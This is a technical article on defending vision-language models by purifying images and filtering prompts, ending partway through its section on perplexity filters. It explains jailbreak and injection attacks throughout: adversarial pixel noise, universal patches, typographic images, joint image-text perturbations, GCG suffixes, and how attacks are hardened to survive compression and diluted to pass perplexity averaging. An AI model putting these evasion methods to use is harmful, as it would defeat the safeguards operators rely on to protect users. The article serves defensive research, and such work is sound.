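# Defending vision-language models by cleaning images and filtering text

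## How images and text reach the model, and what an attacker can change

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers use VLMs in commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in software agents that read screenshots, and in moderation systems that screen uploaded pictures. An attacker can alter the image, the prompt or both to make the model describe a scene that is not there, repeat a phrase of the attacker's choosing, or answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers call an image or text altered for such a purpose an adversarial input.

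Developers can respond to attacks by retraining the model, which changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Many operators cannot do this because they rent the model through an interface, but they can still clean or filter its inputs. Visual sanitisation changes the image before it reaches the model. One method, diffusion purification, adds noise to the image and then removes it with an image-generating model. Textual filtering checks, rewrites or rejects the prompt. How well this combined defence can work depends on how images and text move through the system and where the attacker has placed the harmful signal.

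### From upload to answer

When a user uploads a photograph of a restaurant bill and asks for the total, the software first resizes the photograph to the dimensions the model accepts. An image encoder, often a version of CLIP (a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions), turns the pixels into a list of vectors. A connector then projects these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual way to build a VLM. The language model then processes the image vectors and the question as a single sequence and produces its answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time.

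Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the same route as encoding, fusion and output:

$$Z_{\text{image}} = E_{\text{image}}(X_{\text{image}}), \qquad Z_{\text{text}} = E_{\text{text}}(X_{\text{text}})$$

$$Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_{\text{image}}, Z_{\text{text}}), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}})$$

A defender who cannot modify the weights cannot change $E$, $f_{\text{fuse}}$ or $g$, but can still change the inputs, $X_{\text{image}}$ and $X_{\text{text}}$. The defender can place a cleaning step $S$ between the upload and the image encoder, and a filter $T$ between the prompt and the language model, so that the model works on $S(X_{\text{image}})$ and $T(X_{\text{text}})$. The defender can also check the finished answer, but only after the model has produced the content.

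Because $S$ and $T$ each handle one channel while the model combines them, this arrangement can miss harm that arises only from the combination. For example, a photograph of a machine part and the question "how do I make this?" are each harmless alone but may be harmful together.

Images also tend to be easier to attack than text. An attacker can change hundreds of thousands of pixel values at once, each by a tiny amount, but can only change text by swapping one discrete token for another. Developers commonly freeze the image encoder when they join it to a language model, and Ye and colleagues argue that this leaves the encoder without safety training.

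The route an image takes into the model affects how much of an attack gets through, even with no defence in place. BLIP-2, an open model from 2023, has a narrow connector that compresses every image into 32 vectors before the language model receives it. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) gave four open VLMs images with adversarial noise. The noise changed the answers of three models on nearly every trial, but it changed none of BLIP-2's answers in 2,205 trials, even though they had optimised the attack against BLIP-2 among others. They suspect the narrow connector, the halving of image resolution on the way in, or a flaw in their own attack, but did not run the experiment that would show which is responsible. If resolution matters, resizing images already gives some of the protection that a cleaner would.

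### Goals, access and scores

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in material it has to process. The person typing a jailbreak is usually the attacker, whereas the person whose assistant reads a poisoned web page is a victim who typed something innocent. Some attackers only want the model to misdescribe a picture.

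Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to make a chosen output more likely. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. Ye and colleagues add a grey-box level for attackers who know the architecture but not the weights, and use the same three levels for defenders. An operator who rents a model is a black-box defender.

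*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of black-box attack, query-based and transfer-based. In a query-based attack, the attacker tries many variants on the target and learns from the responses. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker optimises the input on a surrogate, an open model run privately, and then submits the result to the target. Transfer-based attacks are harder for an operator to deal with because the target's logs show none of the preparation.

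Papers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. For $N$ harmful requests with responses $y_k$, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big(J(y_k) = 1\big)$$

where $J$ is the judge and $\mathbb{I}$ counts one for each success. Everything hangs on $J$. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-6 whether the response was harmful. Nie and colleagues counted a success when the model's description of a doctored image resembled its description of the attacker's target picture, with a similarity score above 0.5. Two percentages from papers with different judges are not comparable, however alike they look.

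### Where the harmful signal sits

Jain and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal. Sorting them by location is more useful for building an input defence, because an attack's location determines which half of the defence, image cleaning or text filtering, can act on it.

The attacker may put the signal in a text suffix, a string of tokens found by automated search and appended to a request. A text filter receives the whole string. Because strings found this way tend to look like gibberish, the filter can test for high perplexity, which means that a language model finds the text improbable. Image cleaning does not help here because the attack does not use the image.

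In a pixel-noise attack, by contrast, the prompt is an ordinary question, so a text filter has nothing to find, while the image carries a pattern too faint for most people to notice. Papers commonly cap the change to any colour value at 16 steps out of 255. Under that cap, Nie and colleagues averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. On six of those models, halving the cap to 8 steps cut the average from 81.4% to 47.7%. Because the attack depends on small numerical differences, a cleaning step has a fair chance of disrupting it.

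Using a second VLM to inspect the images is less promising because it has the same weakness as the model it protects. Nie and colleagues added their noise to violent, sexual, shocking and illegal content and asked models whether it was unsafe. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

Some optimised images are easy to spot. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) produced a patch on a blank background, with shapes that resemble letters. The shapes emerged because the team optimised the patch under random shifts, rotations and rescaling, and penalised roughness between neighbouring pixels. A person would notice at once that the image isn't a photograph, and a classifier probably could too. However, large smooth shapes are harder to remove by cleaning the image than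 fine grain is.

In a typographic image, the harmful request appears as readable words, and the prompt only asks the model to act on them. Noise removal leaves the letters legible, and a filter that checks only the prompt never receives them. The defence therefore needs a step that extracts the words from the image.

Bimodal attacks alter the image and the text together. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) presents one called MMAS, which optimises one image perturbation and one text perturbation jointly and applies the same pair to any picture and prompt. The aim was to make the model answer with a set phrase, in most tests "I am sorry", rather than to jailbreak it. The main results are scores for how similar the answer was to that phrase. On LLaVA, an open VLM, the score was about 0.42 with clean inputs, 0.69 with only the image perturbation, 0.68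 with only the text perturbation and 0.87 with both. Blocking one perturbation would therefore weaken such an attack but not stop it.

The text half of MMAS is a small shift to the vectors that represent the prompt. A filter that reads the prompt's words would not detect this shift, but an attacker who can only type could not submit it either. Fang and colleagues report success rates of 38% to 50% on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, models from 2024 and early 2025, and the image half presumably accounts for most of that success. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs universal image noise with the substitution of an ordinary word in the text, and targets models that match images with captions. A filter can inspect the substituted word, but a single plausible word gives a perplexity test little evidence of an attack.

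Finally, Ye and colleagues note that jailbreaks often need no perturbation. The attacker asks outright, wraps the request in a story or encodes it in a cipher. A plain request has no anomalies in its form, so only a filter that judges meaning can catch it, and the filter must also decode an encoded request. In tests by Cui and colleagues, LLaVA-1.6, from 2024, complied with 80% of the plain requests in SafeBench, a collection of harmful questions. Zhang and colleagues measured 5% to 6% for plain text on three newer open models, using different requests. An ASR is hard to interpret without the model's compliance rate on plain requests.

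### What "universal" can mean

Universal suffixes date from 2023, when Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search that swaps single tokens until one suffix gets a model to comply with many harmful requests. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues recount in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that suffixes found on open models also jailbroke commercial ones, including ChatGPT and Claude.

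The word "universal" now describes three separate properties of an attack. An attack can be universal across requests if one suffix or image gets the model to answer many different questions it would otherwise refuse. It can be universal across images if one pattern of pixel changes works on any picture the attacker adds it to. Or it can be universal across models, which most authors call transferability.

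An attack may have one of these properties and lack the others. The noise of Nie and colleagues works across models and across questions about the picture, but the attacker has to compute it again for every picture. A typographic image often works on many models but spells out only one request. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes an attack meant to work across both images and models, in which one perturbation has to steer arbitrary pictures towards a chosen target on commercial systems. On pictures outside the training set, it improved on the best earlier universal method by 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0, both now older models.

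If the same input works across many requests, one person can craft it and thousands can copy it, but an operator can also blocklist that fixed string or picture. Attackers may be able to get around the blocklist with variants. Zhang and colleagues took two images that jailbroke the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and found a continuous path of images between them. All 21 images they sampled along the path jailbroke the model, so an attacker has a practically endless supply of variants.

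Image attacks long transferred poorly between models. Two 2024 studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks from one VLM to another, while text suffixes did transfer, though erratically. Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation using a toy example. A network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input and $w$ is a set of readout weights. A second network can compute the same function with a transformed representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and readout $Q^{T}w$, for any invertible matrix $Q$. Changing the input $x$ changes both outputs by the same amount. But adding a shift $\delta$ to the representation changes the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, which is generally different. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the strongest shift against the first network has, on average, only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi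 H)}$ of its effect on the second. For $H = 4{,}096$, a common width, that is roughly 1%.

On this account, words are the true input of a VLM, and a picture acts more like a shift in the model's representations. This explains well why image attacks failed to transfer between models in 2024. It also allows for exceptions, since attacks do transfer when two models' representations line up. The claim that image attacks do not transfer is now out of date, because attackers have learned to look for such alignment. Nie and colleagues compared CLIP encoders with the image encoders of two open VLMs, found that some late layers matched more closely than the final ones, and aimed their noise at the late layers as a group.

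### How far a single image carries

The evidence that one image can unlock many requests is strongest on open models. Zhang and colleagues optimised a universal image on Qwen3-VL-8B, where it unlocked 34 of 40 requests that were not used in the optimisation, compared with 17 for an older method. The same image unlocked 22 on InternVL3.5-8B, which was not used to build it. Zhang and colleagues also report success rates of 42% on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those figures are for images optimised for particular requests, not for a universal image.

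For commercial models there is UltraBreak, the patch that Cui and colleagues optimised on a single open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They tested one image per configuration against every request and every model. Across three small commercial models it averaged 32.26%:

| Model | No attack | With UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.00% | 38.78% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28.00% | 42.00% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6.00% | 16.00% |
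| Average | 20.00% | 32.26% |

The models answered about 12 percentage points more of the requests with the attack than without it, and the test left out the most harmful requests. The method pairs the image with fixed wording that tells the model how to begin its answer, and this wording probably contributes to the effect. Because the wording is in the prompt, a text filter can inspect it. On AdvBench, another set of harmful instructions, four open models complied with 25% of requests on text alone and 58% with the image added.

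Liu and Lao got a far smaller number when they tested an attacker who controls only the pixels of a picture and wants a particular phrase, such as a web address, to appear in the reply. In their scenario, a user uploads the picture and asks an innocent question, such as what it shows. Using seven phrases, seven pictures, three groups of surrogate models and fifteen questions, they collected 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean picture and one to the doctored version. The doctored picture changed the answer in 66.4% of pairs but produced the attacker's exact phrase in 2 pairs. Counting any trace of the intended theme raises the total to 50 pairs, or 0.76%.

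The results are consistent because the attacks have different goals. UltraBreak succeeds if the model helps, in any wording, with a harmful request that the attacker has typed. The injection attack succeeds only if the model's answer to an unsuspecting user contains the attacker's own words. Thousands of different outputs can count as compliance or as a changed description, but the injection attack requires one exact phrase.

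The rate of 2 in 6,615 is also not a reliable estimate of the danger from injected images. Liu and Lao attribute part of the failure to their own pipeline, which builds an image that encodes the phrase, then uses a separate, ready-made network to turn that image into faint noise for an ordinary photograph. The conversion kept the general subject but lost the wording, so "card number" came out as "account number". Both verbatim hits involved a web address, and the one they describe in detail occurred on a screenshot of computer code, where an address does not look out of place. All four models had fewer than four billion parameters. One manual attempt on GPT-4o failed, as its reply mentioned the distortion and read the original code correctly.

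The attacker's goal also affects which half of a defence can stop the attack. In a jailbreak like UltraBreak, the harmful request is in the text prompt, so a competent text filter can stop it regardless of the image. An injected image comes with an innocent question, so the defence has to rely on the image side alone.

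## Cleaning the image

Cleaning an uploaded picture can take anywhere from a hundredth of a second to a minute, depending on the method. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, class such cleaning as a training-free defence because it does not change the model's weights. Most of the methods below fit that description, but one retrains part of the model and another has to read the model's internal values.

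### Compression, blur and resizing

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. If the attacker's noise is too weak to push a value past a rounding boundary, the rounding removes it. The same rounding also degrades fine texture and the edges of small letters, especially at low quality settings.

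JPEG is much less effective against larger attacks. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, tested a trainable version, JPEG-DL, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. They scored the model's photo captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. The model scored 115.5 on unattacked pictures. An attack that changed each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255 reduced the score to 4.0, and JPEG-DL raised it to 106.4. With JPEG-DL, the model scored only 77.2 against a 4-step attack and 5.0 against a 16-step attack.

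Blur and resizing have a different weakness. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, point out that such operations are mostly linear and so remove little of a perturbation. If $B$ is the blur, $x$ the clean picture and $\delta$ the attacker's change, then

$$B(x + \delta) = Bx + B\delta$$

The blurred image still contains the blurred attack, $B\delta$. When $\delta$ changes sign from one pixel to the next, neighbouring values cancel and $B\delta$ is small, but blurring barely changes a broad, smooth $\delta$. It also removes thin strokes and other fine details from $x$.

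Attackers can also prepare for ordinary image handling without knowing which defence is in place. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) built web-shop pages with five products each and altered one product photo so that an agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B would choose the wrong item. They allowed changes of up to 64 steps, which people can see, and optimised them to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur. The attack worked on 37 of 60 pages. When they halved the photo's resolution, compressed it at JPEG quality 75 and enlarged it again, the attack still worked on 31.

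### Adding random noise

Adding random noise to the image works poorly on its own as a defense for VLMs that write free text, and it can make the model less safe. People might still try it because it takes almost no computation and seems a natural defense against an attack that depends on exact pixel values.

Wang and colleagues measured this with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. They paired 1,200 of the hardest prompts with a picture and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was toxic. With a clean picture, MiniGPT-4-13B, from 2023, gave toxic answers to 34.8% of the prompts. With about 30 steps of random noise added to the same picture, the share rose to 44.1%. It also rose for newer models, from 36.8% to 39.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 43.9% to 51.5% for InternVL2.5-8B. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers train these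 models on too few noisy pictures.

Adding random noise to an image does not reliably undo an attack either. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, attacked InstructBLIP-7B, a 2023 model, on questions about photographs, and its score fell from 75.95 to 24.88. Noise of up to 16 steps left the score at 24.80, and noise of up to 32 steps raised it only to 31.34.

Fu and Zhang list a noise-based method, AOM, that raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 14.7% to 74.65% on Caltech101, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. But in that test the attacker could change each pixel value by only 1 step, and CLIP only had to pick a label from a list. Besides adding noise, AOM uses the noisy picture as a reference point and moves CLIP's internal representation of the attacked picture towards a cleaner one.

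F3 applies a similar idea to VLMs. When a VLM writes the first token of its answer, it gives each part of the image a weight, called attention. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that an attack distorts these weights, and that random noise moves them back towards their clean values even though the answer stays wrong. F3 therefore makes a noisy copy $x^R$ of the attacked picture $x'$, records the attention $A$ for both, and computes how each pixel affects the difference:

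$$g = \nabla_{x'} \lVert A(x') - A(x^R) \rVert_2, \qquad x^p = x' - \beta\, m \cdot \text{sign}(g)$$

Here $x^p$ is the picture the model finally receives, $\beta$ is the largest permitted change, and $m$ is a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, larger where the gradient $g$ is larger. The result looks noisier than the attacked picture. With $\beta$ at 32 steps, InstructBLIP's score under the same attack rose to 54.74, against 31.34 with undirected noise of the same maximum size. Under a different attack with a 16-step limit, F3 raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 17.19 to 54.92 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 22.66 to 47.58. Both models score between 76 and 81 on clean pictures, so F3 recovers much of the loss but far from all of it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues did not test F3 on jailbreaks.

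### How diffusion purification works

Noise is more useful as a defence if it is removed before the model sees the picture. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced this method, called DiffPure, for image classifiers. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in many small steps.

The first stage adds noise. Time $t$ runs from 0, the uploaded picture, to 1, almost pure noise. At time $t$ the picture is

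$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\, x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t)}\, \epsilon$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked picture, $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha(t)$ falls from 1 towards 0. In the version that Fu and colleagues use, $\alpha(t) = \exp(-0.1t - 9.95t^2)$.

The second stage starts from $x(t)$ and works back to time 0. At each step the network estimates which part of the current picture is noise. The program subtracts a little of it, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats. In continuous form, with $\beta(t)$ as the rate at which the first stage added noise, the reverse process is

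$$d\hat{x} = \left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\hat{x} - \beta(t)\nabla \log p_t(\hat{x})\right]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\, d\bar{w}$$

The gradient $\nabla \log p_t$ points towards pictures that are more probable at that noise level, and $d\bar{w}$ is the fresh randomness. Because the network was trained on ordinary, clean images, it tends to pull a noisy picture towards an ordinary, clean one, as *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) explains. If the noise has hidden the attacker's pattern, the network is unlikely to restore it.

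To illustrate that condition, suppose an attacker shifts a pixel by 8 steps. The same picture has a faint detail that differs from its background by 20 steps and a strong edge of 100 steps. The table gives the size of all three differences relative to the added noise, at two noise levels.

| | $t = 0.02$ | $t = 0.075$ |
|---|---|---|
| Factor applied to the picture, $\sqrt{\alpha(t)}$ | 0.997 | 0.969 |
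| Standard deviation of the added noise | 9.8 steps | 31.6 steps |
| Attacker's change relative to noise | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Faint detail relative to noise | 2.0 | 0.61 |
| Strong edge relative to noise | 10.1 | 3.1 |

At the lower level, the attacker's change is nearly as large as the noise, so some of the change may survive. At the higher level, the noise is four times as large as the attack, but it also exceeds the faint detail, which the network then has to estimate. The strong edge is still clear. By $t = 0.3$ the noise reaches 99 steps and exceeds even the strong edge, so the network would have to make up much of the picture. These ratios are for single pixels. A denoiser does better on real shapes because it combines evidence from many neighbouring pixels.

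Adding more noise always makes clean and attacked pictures harder to tell apart, a result that *NADD* (2026) traces to the original DiffPure paper, but it also removes more of the pictures' content. In practice, DiffPure stops adding noise early, after 7.5% to 15% of the full process depending on the dataset, according to *LightPure* (2024). *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) notes that running time grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps, so stopping early also saves time.

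Fu and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee for the case where CLIP assigns a label. Write $\sigma(t) = \sqrt{(1-\alpha(t))/\alpha(t)}$ for the noise relative to the picture. The noisy attacked picture most often gets the label of the clean one if

$$\sigma(t) > \frac{2\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ is the least probability of the right label under noise, $p_2$ the greatest probability of any other label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The condition is very demanding. For a 224-by-224 colour picture in which the attacker shifts every value by just 2 steps, and a classifier that is right 99% of the time under noise, it calls for noise of about 330 steps. That is some ten times what DiffPure adds at $t = 0.075$. The case for diffusion purification therefore rests on experiments more than on this theorem.

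### The noise that remains

Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure, at its usual settings, does not fully clean an image. They subtracted the clean original from the purified image and found that the attacker's pattern had turned into something close to Gaussian noise, which is enough to make VLMs less safe.

The results on MiniGPT-4 fit this account. A 32-step attack raised the share of toxic answers from 34.8% to 59.4%. DiffPure with 50 noise steps lowered it to 45.5%, close to the 44.1% that plain noise produces on a clean picture. Tripling the noise steps lowered it only to 42.3%.

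Their remedy, DiffPure-VLM, combines the purifier with a model that tolerates noise. They fine-tuned the image encoder on about 6,500 examples and added random noise to most of the training pictures. Of these examples, 2,000 taught safe behaviour and the rest preserved general skills. For MiniGPT-4 they also trained the connector. The table shows the share of the fine-tuned models' answers that were toxic under a 32-step attack.

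| Fine-tuned model | Clean picture | Attacked | Attacked, then purified (150 noise steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 70.6% | 32.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.6% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 53.7% | 11.9% |

The middle column shows that fine-tuning alone did not stop the attack. With the purifier added, the rates for all three models fell close to or below their own rates on clean pictures. But part of the improvement over the original models comes from the safety examples, since fine-tuning had already cut MiniGPT-4's rate on clean pictures from 34.8% to 16.0%. Defending against stronger attacks took more noise. Against a 64-step attack, MiniGPT-4's rate was 30.3% with 50 noise steps and 10.6% with 100.

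Wang and colleagues also compared DiffPure with JailGuard, a detector that makes several masked, flipped, blurred or resized copies of a picture and checks whether the model's answers disagree. On the fine-tuned LLaVA, JailGuard cut the rate from 62.5% to 48.9%, while DiffPure cut it to 43.9%. JailGuard also required the model to answer each request several times.

### Choosing the amount of noise

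A defender does not know how strong the next attack will be, so any fixed amount of noise will be too much for some pictures and too little for others. DiffCAP, proposed by Fu and colleagues, sets the amount for each picture. It adds noise in small increments and runs the picture through a CLIP encoder after each one. Once two successive representations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, it stops adding noise and passes the picture to the diffusion model. Fu and colleagues reason that a little noise changes an attacked picture's representation a lot, but that the representation settles once the noise has overwhelmed the attack. They set the 0.96 threshold using 100 pairs of clean and attacked pictures.

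On the captioning task with LLaVA-1.5-7B, DiffCAP scored 116.9 under a 4-step attack and 109.7 under a 16-step attack, compared with 105.0 and 100.0 for DiffPure. On general questions about photographs, the 4-step attack reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 74.5% to zero, and DiffCAP restored it to 68.5%. DiffCAP also worked against attacks that steer MiniGPT-4 towards a caption of the attacker's choice. It reduced the similarity between the answer and the target from 0.730 to 0.465, compared with 0.419 for unrelated clean pictures.

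The stopping rule is not fully automatic. Fu and colleagues imposed a minimum amount of noise for attacks above 4 steps, but a real operator would not know when to apply that minimum. Applying it to every picture would sacrifice some of the benefit of adapting to each one.

Lin and colleagues are more sceptical about adaptation. On their web-shop pages, they tested Divide-and-Conquer, a purifier that adds more noise to the regions the model attends to. Under the 64-step attack described above, the agent still chose correctly on 85.0% of the pages. JPEG, plain noise and colour reduction reached at most 40.0% at settings that harmed clean pages no more than Divide-and-Conquer did. But a single fixed noise level for the whole page protected the agent just as well as levels or regions the purifier estimated from the image. Both findings may be right, because Fu and colleagues compared DiffCAP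 with DiffPure at a fixed setting and used fainter attacks, whereas Lin and colleagues compared methods that did equal harm to clean inputs. For an operator facing visible, hardened attacks, a well-chosen fixed level looks like the simpler option.

How the purifier handles resolution matters more. DiffPure-VLM shrinks every picture to 256 by 256 pixels because its diffusion model works at that size. When Lin and colleagues did the same with Divide-and-Conquer, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 35.7 percentage points on questions about text in clean photographs. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced the loss to 4.0 points, but only with a vote over 20 separate purifications of each photograph.

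### Denoisers trained on attacked pictures

DiffPure's network has never seen an attack. It learns only what ordinary pictures look like. Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *CODEFEND*, instead train a denoiser on pairs that consist of an attacked picture and its clean original. They start from InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions, and tell it to remove adversarial noise while keeping the details. The training objective is

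$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - U_\theta(z_t, t, E(x_{\text{adv}}), c) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $z_t$ is a compressed version of the clean picture with noise $\epsilon$ added, $E(x_{\text{adv}})$ the compressed attacked picture and $c$ the instruction. The network $U_\theta$ has to predict the noise, and so learns to rebuild the clean picture while looking at the attacked one.

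CoDefend also changes the prompt. Zhu and colleagues searched for short prefixes that helped the open models BLIP and BLIP-2 answer questions about purified images correctly. They then trained a small language model, LLaMA-2 7B, to write a prefix for any question. The prefix helps the model answer but does not check or reject what the user typed.

Zhu and colleagues first tested the system on kinds of attack it had seen in training. One of these made BLIP-2 produce the attacker's caption every time. DiffPure and CoDefend both cut that rate to zero, but they differed in accuracy on questions about the pictures. Accuracy was 31.25% with no defence, 46.88% with DiffPure, 62.50% with CoDefend's denoiser, and 65.63% with the denoiser and prefix. These percentages correspond to 10, 15, 20 and 21 correct answers out of 32, so the prefix accounts for one extra correct answer.

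Zhu and colleagues made the test harder by training the denoiser on one attack and testing it on three others against BLIP. The table shows the question-answering accuracy.

| Unseen attack on BLIP | No defence | DiffPure | Denoiser | Denoiser and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLATTACK | 50.42% | 44.54% | 58.82% | 50.42% |
| BSA | 61.83% | 50.38% | 64.12% | 56.49% |
| TRANSFER | 53.54% | 74.80% | 88.98% | 82.68% |

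The denoiser helped in all three cases, while DiffPure made matters worse in two. The prefix lowered accuracy in all three, and under BSA the complete system did worse than no defence. However, the prefix helped slightly on BLIP-2, and DiffPure beat CoDefend against the TRANSFER attack on MiniGPT-4. The denoiser is the valuable part of CoDefend, and an operator could reasonably leave out the prefix.

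### What each method asks of the operator

An operator who rents a model through an API can use only methods that don't need access to its internals. That excludes DiffPure-VLM, which changes the weights, and F3, which doesn't change them but needs gradients and attention values. The times below come from different machines and tasks, so they can be compared only roughly.

| Method | Access to the VLM | Running time |
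|---|---|---|
| JPEG-DL | None | 0.01 seconds per picture |
| F3 | Gradients and attention values | About 4 times that of the undefended model |
| DiffCAP | None, but uses a separate CLIP encoder | 1.1 seconds per picture |
| DiffPure | None | 2.3 seconds per picture, or about 50 times the undefended model in the F3 tests |
| DiffPure-VLM | Fine-tuning, about 3 hours on one A100 processor | One DiffPure pass per picture |
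| CoDefend | None, but needs its own trained denoiser and prefix writer | One diffusion pass and one run of a 7-billion-parameter language model |

The number of denoising steps can matter more than the choice of method. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Divide-and-Conquer's original 200-step procedure took 64 seconds for one pass over a photograph. A four-step version took 1.4 seconds and harmed clean pictures about as much.

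### When the cleaned picture is further from the original

In 2024, Bai and colleagues raised the theoretical objection that a picture purified by DiffPure could differ more from the clean original than the attacked picture does. Zhu and colleagues take up this objection.

CoDefend responds to this objection by training its denoiser on pairs of attacked and original pictures, so that it has the right original to aim for. Zhu and colleagues purified 121 attacked pictures and compared the results with the originals using BLIP-2's image encoder. The similarity was 0.84 for their denoiser and 0.50 for InstructPix2Pix without the extra training. This shows that the training works, but the comparison leaves out DiffPure, the method the objection was about. Their captioning results are better evidence on that point, because CoDefend harmed captions of clean pictures less than DiffPure did.

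Purifying an attacked picture can leave its pixels further from the original than the attack did. Fu and colleagues measured this on LLaVA, using an attack that changed no pixel value by more than 4 steps. Their figures correspond to a typical error of about 14 steps after purification with DiffPure and 8 with DiffCAP. Yet the caption score rose from 3.1 to 105.0 with DiffPure and 116.9 with DiffCAP. An attacker picks the few directions in which a small change has a large effect on the model, while a purifier's errors mostly fall in directions that affect it much less. Distance from the original is therefore a poor measure of whether an attack has survived. It is a better guide to lost detail, which matters most when the question depends on small print.

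### What pixel cleaning leaves in place

The purifier preserves large, high-contrast features in a user's picture, so some attacks, such as large written instructions, also survive. A black letter on a white background differs from its surroundings by 255 steps, about eight times the noise in the example at $t = 0.075$, and a large letter covers thousands of pixels. Diffusion models are also trained on many pictures of signs, labels and posters, so they restore words as an ordinary part of the image. Enough noise to destroy a large written instruction would also destroy most of the photograph around it.

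Harmful subject matter survives purification because it is not a perturbation. Even a perfect purifier would return a clean photograph of a weapon unchanged.

The purifier does not process text, so a text suffix that works with a clean picture, or with no picture, will usually work just as well after purification. Fu and colleagues say that DiffCAP does not currently defend against attacks on text or joint attacks on text and image.

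A small jailbreak test of DiffCAP shows the limit of cleaning images. MiniGPT-4 received 40 harmful requests and gave 16 harmful answers with a clean picture, 24 with a 16-step adversarial picture, and 14 after DiffCAP had cleaned that picture. DiffCAP removed the picture's contribution, but the model still answered about a third of the requests because of the text alone.

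## Filtering the text against universal adversarial suffixes

Cleaning the image does not affect an adversarial suffix, so the defender has to stop it in the text. A text defence can reject prompts that look unnatural, alter the prompt to disable the suffix, warn the model, or check the prompt with a classifier trained on known attacks. Each method relies on some property of the suffix and fails against suffixes that lack it. Most of the evidence comes from language models that take no images, but it should carry over to VLMs reasonably well because the filter acts before the model combines the text with the image.

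### Scoring how improbable the text is

A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number for the whole text. For a prompt of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely ones. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. The filter relies on the suffix being gibberish, as GCG suffixes usually are.

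Adversarial suffixes can give a prompt much higher perplexity than ordinary text. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities between 5.6 and 320 for the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, and above 6,000 for most prompts with a GCG suffix. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request and tested it on five small open chat models. The filter caught at least 99% of the GCG prompts on every model.

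However, an average over the whole prompt can hide a suffix. Suppose the model needs 3 nats per token for a 200-token prompt (a nat is the unit of $-\log p$ with natural logarithms), and the attacker appends 20 tokens at 8 nats each. The scores for the whole prompt and for the last 20 tokens are

$$\exp\left(\frac{200 \cdot 3 + 20 \cdot 8}{220}\right) \approx 32, \qquad \exp(8) \approx 2{,}980$$

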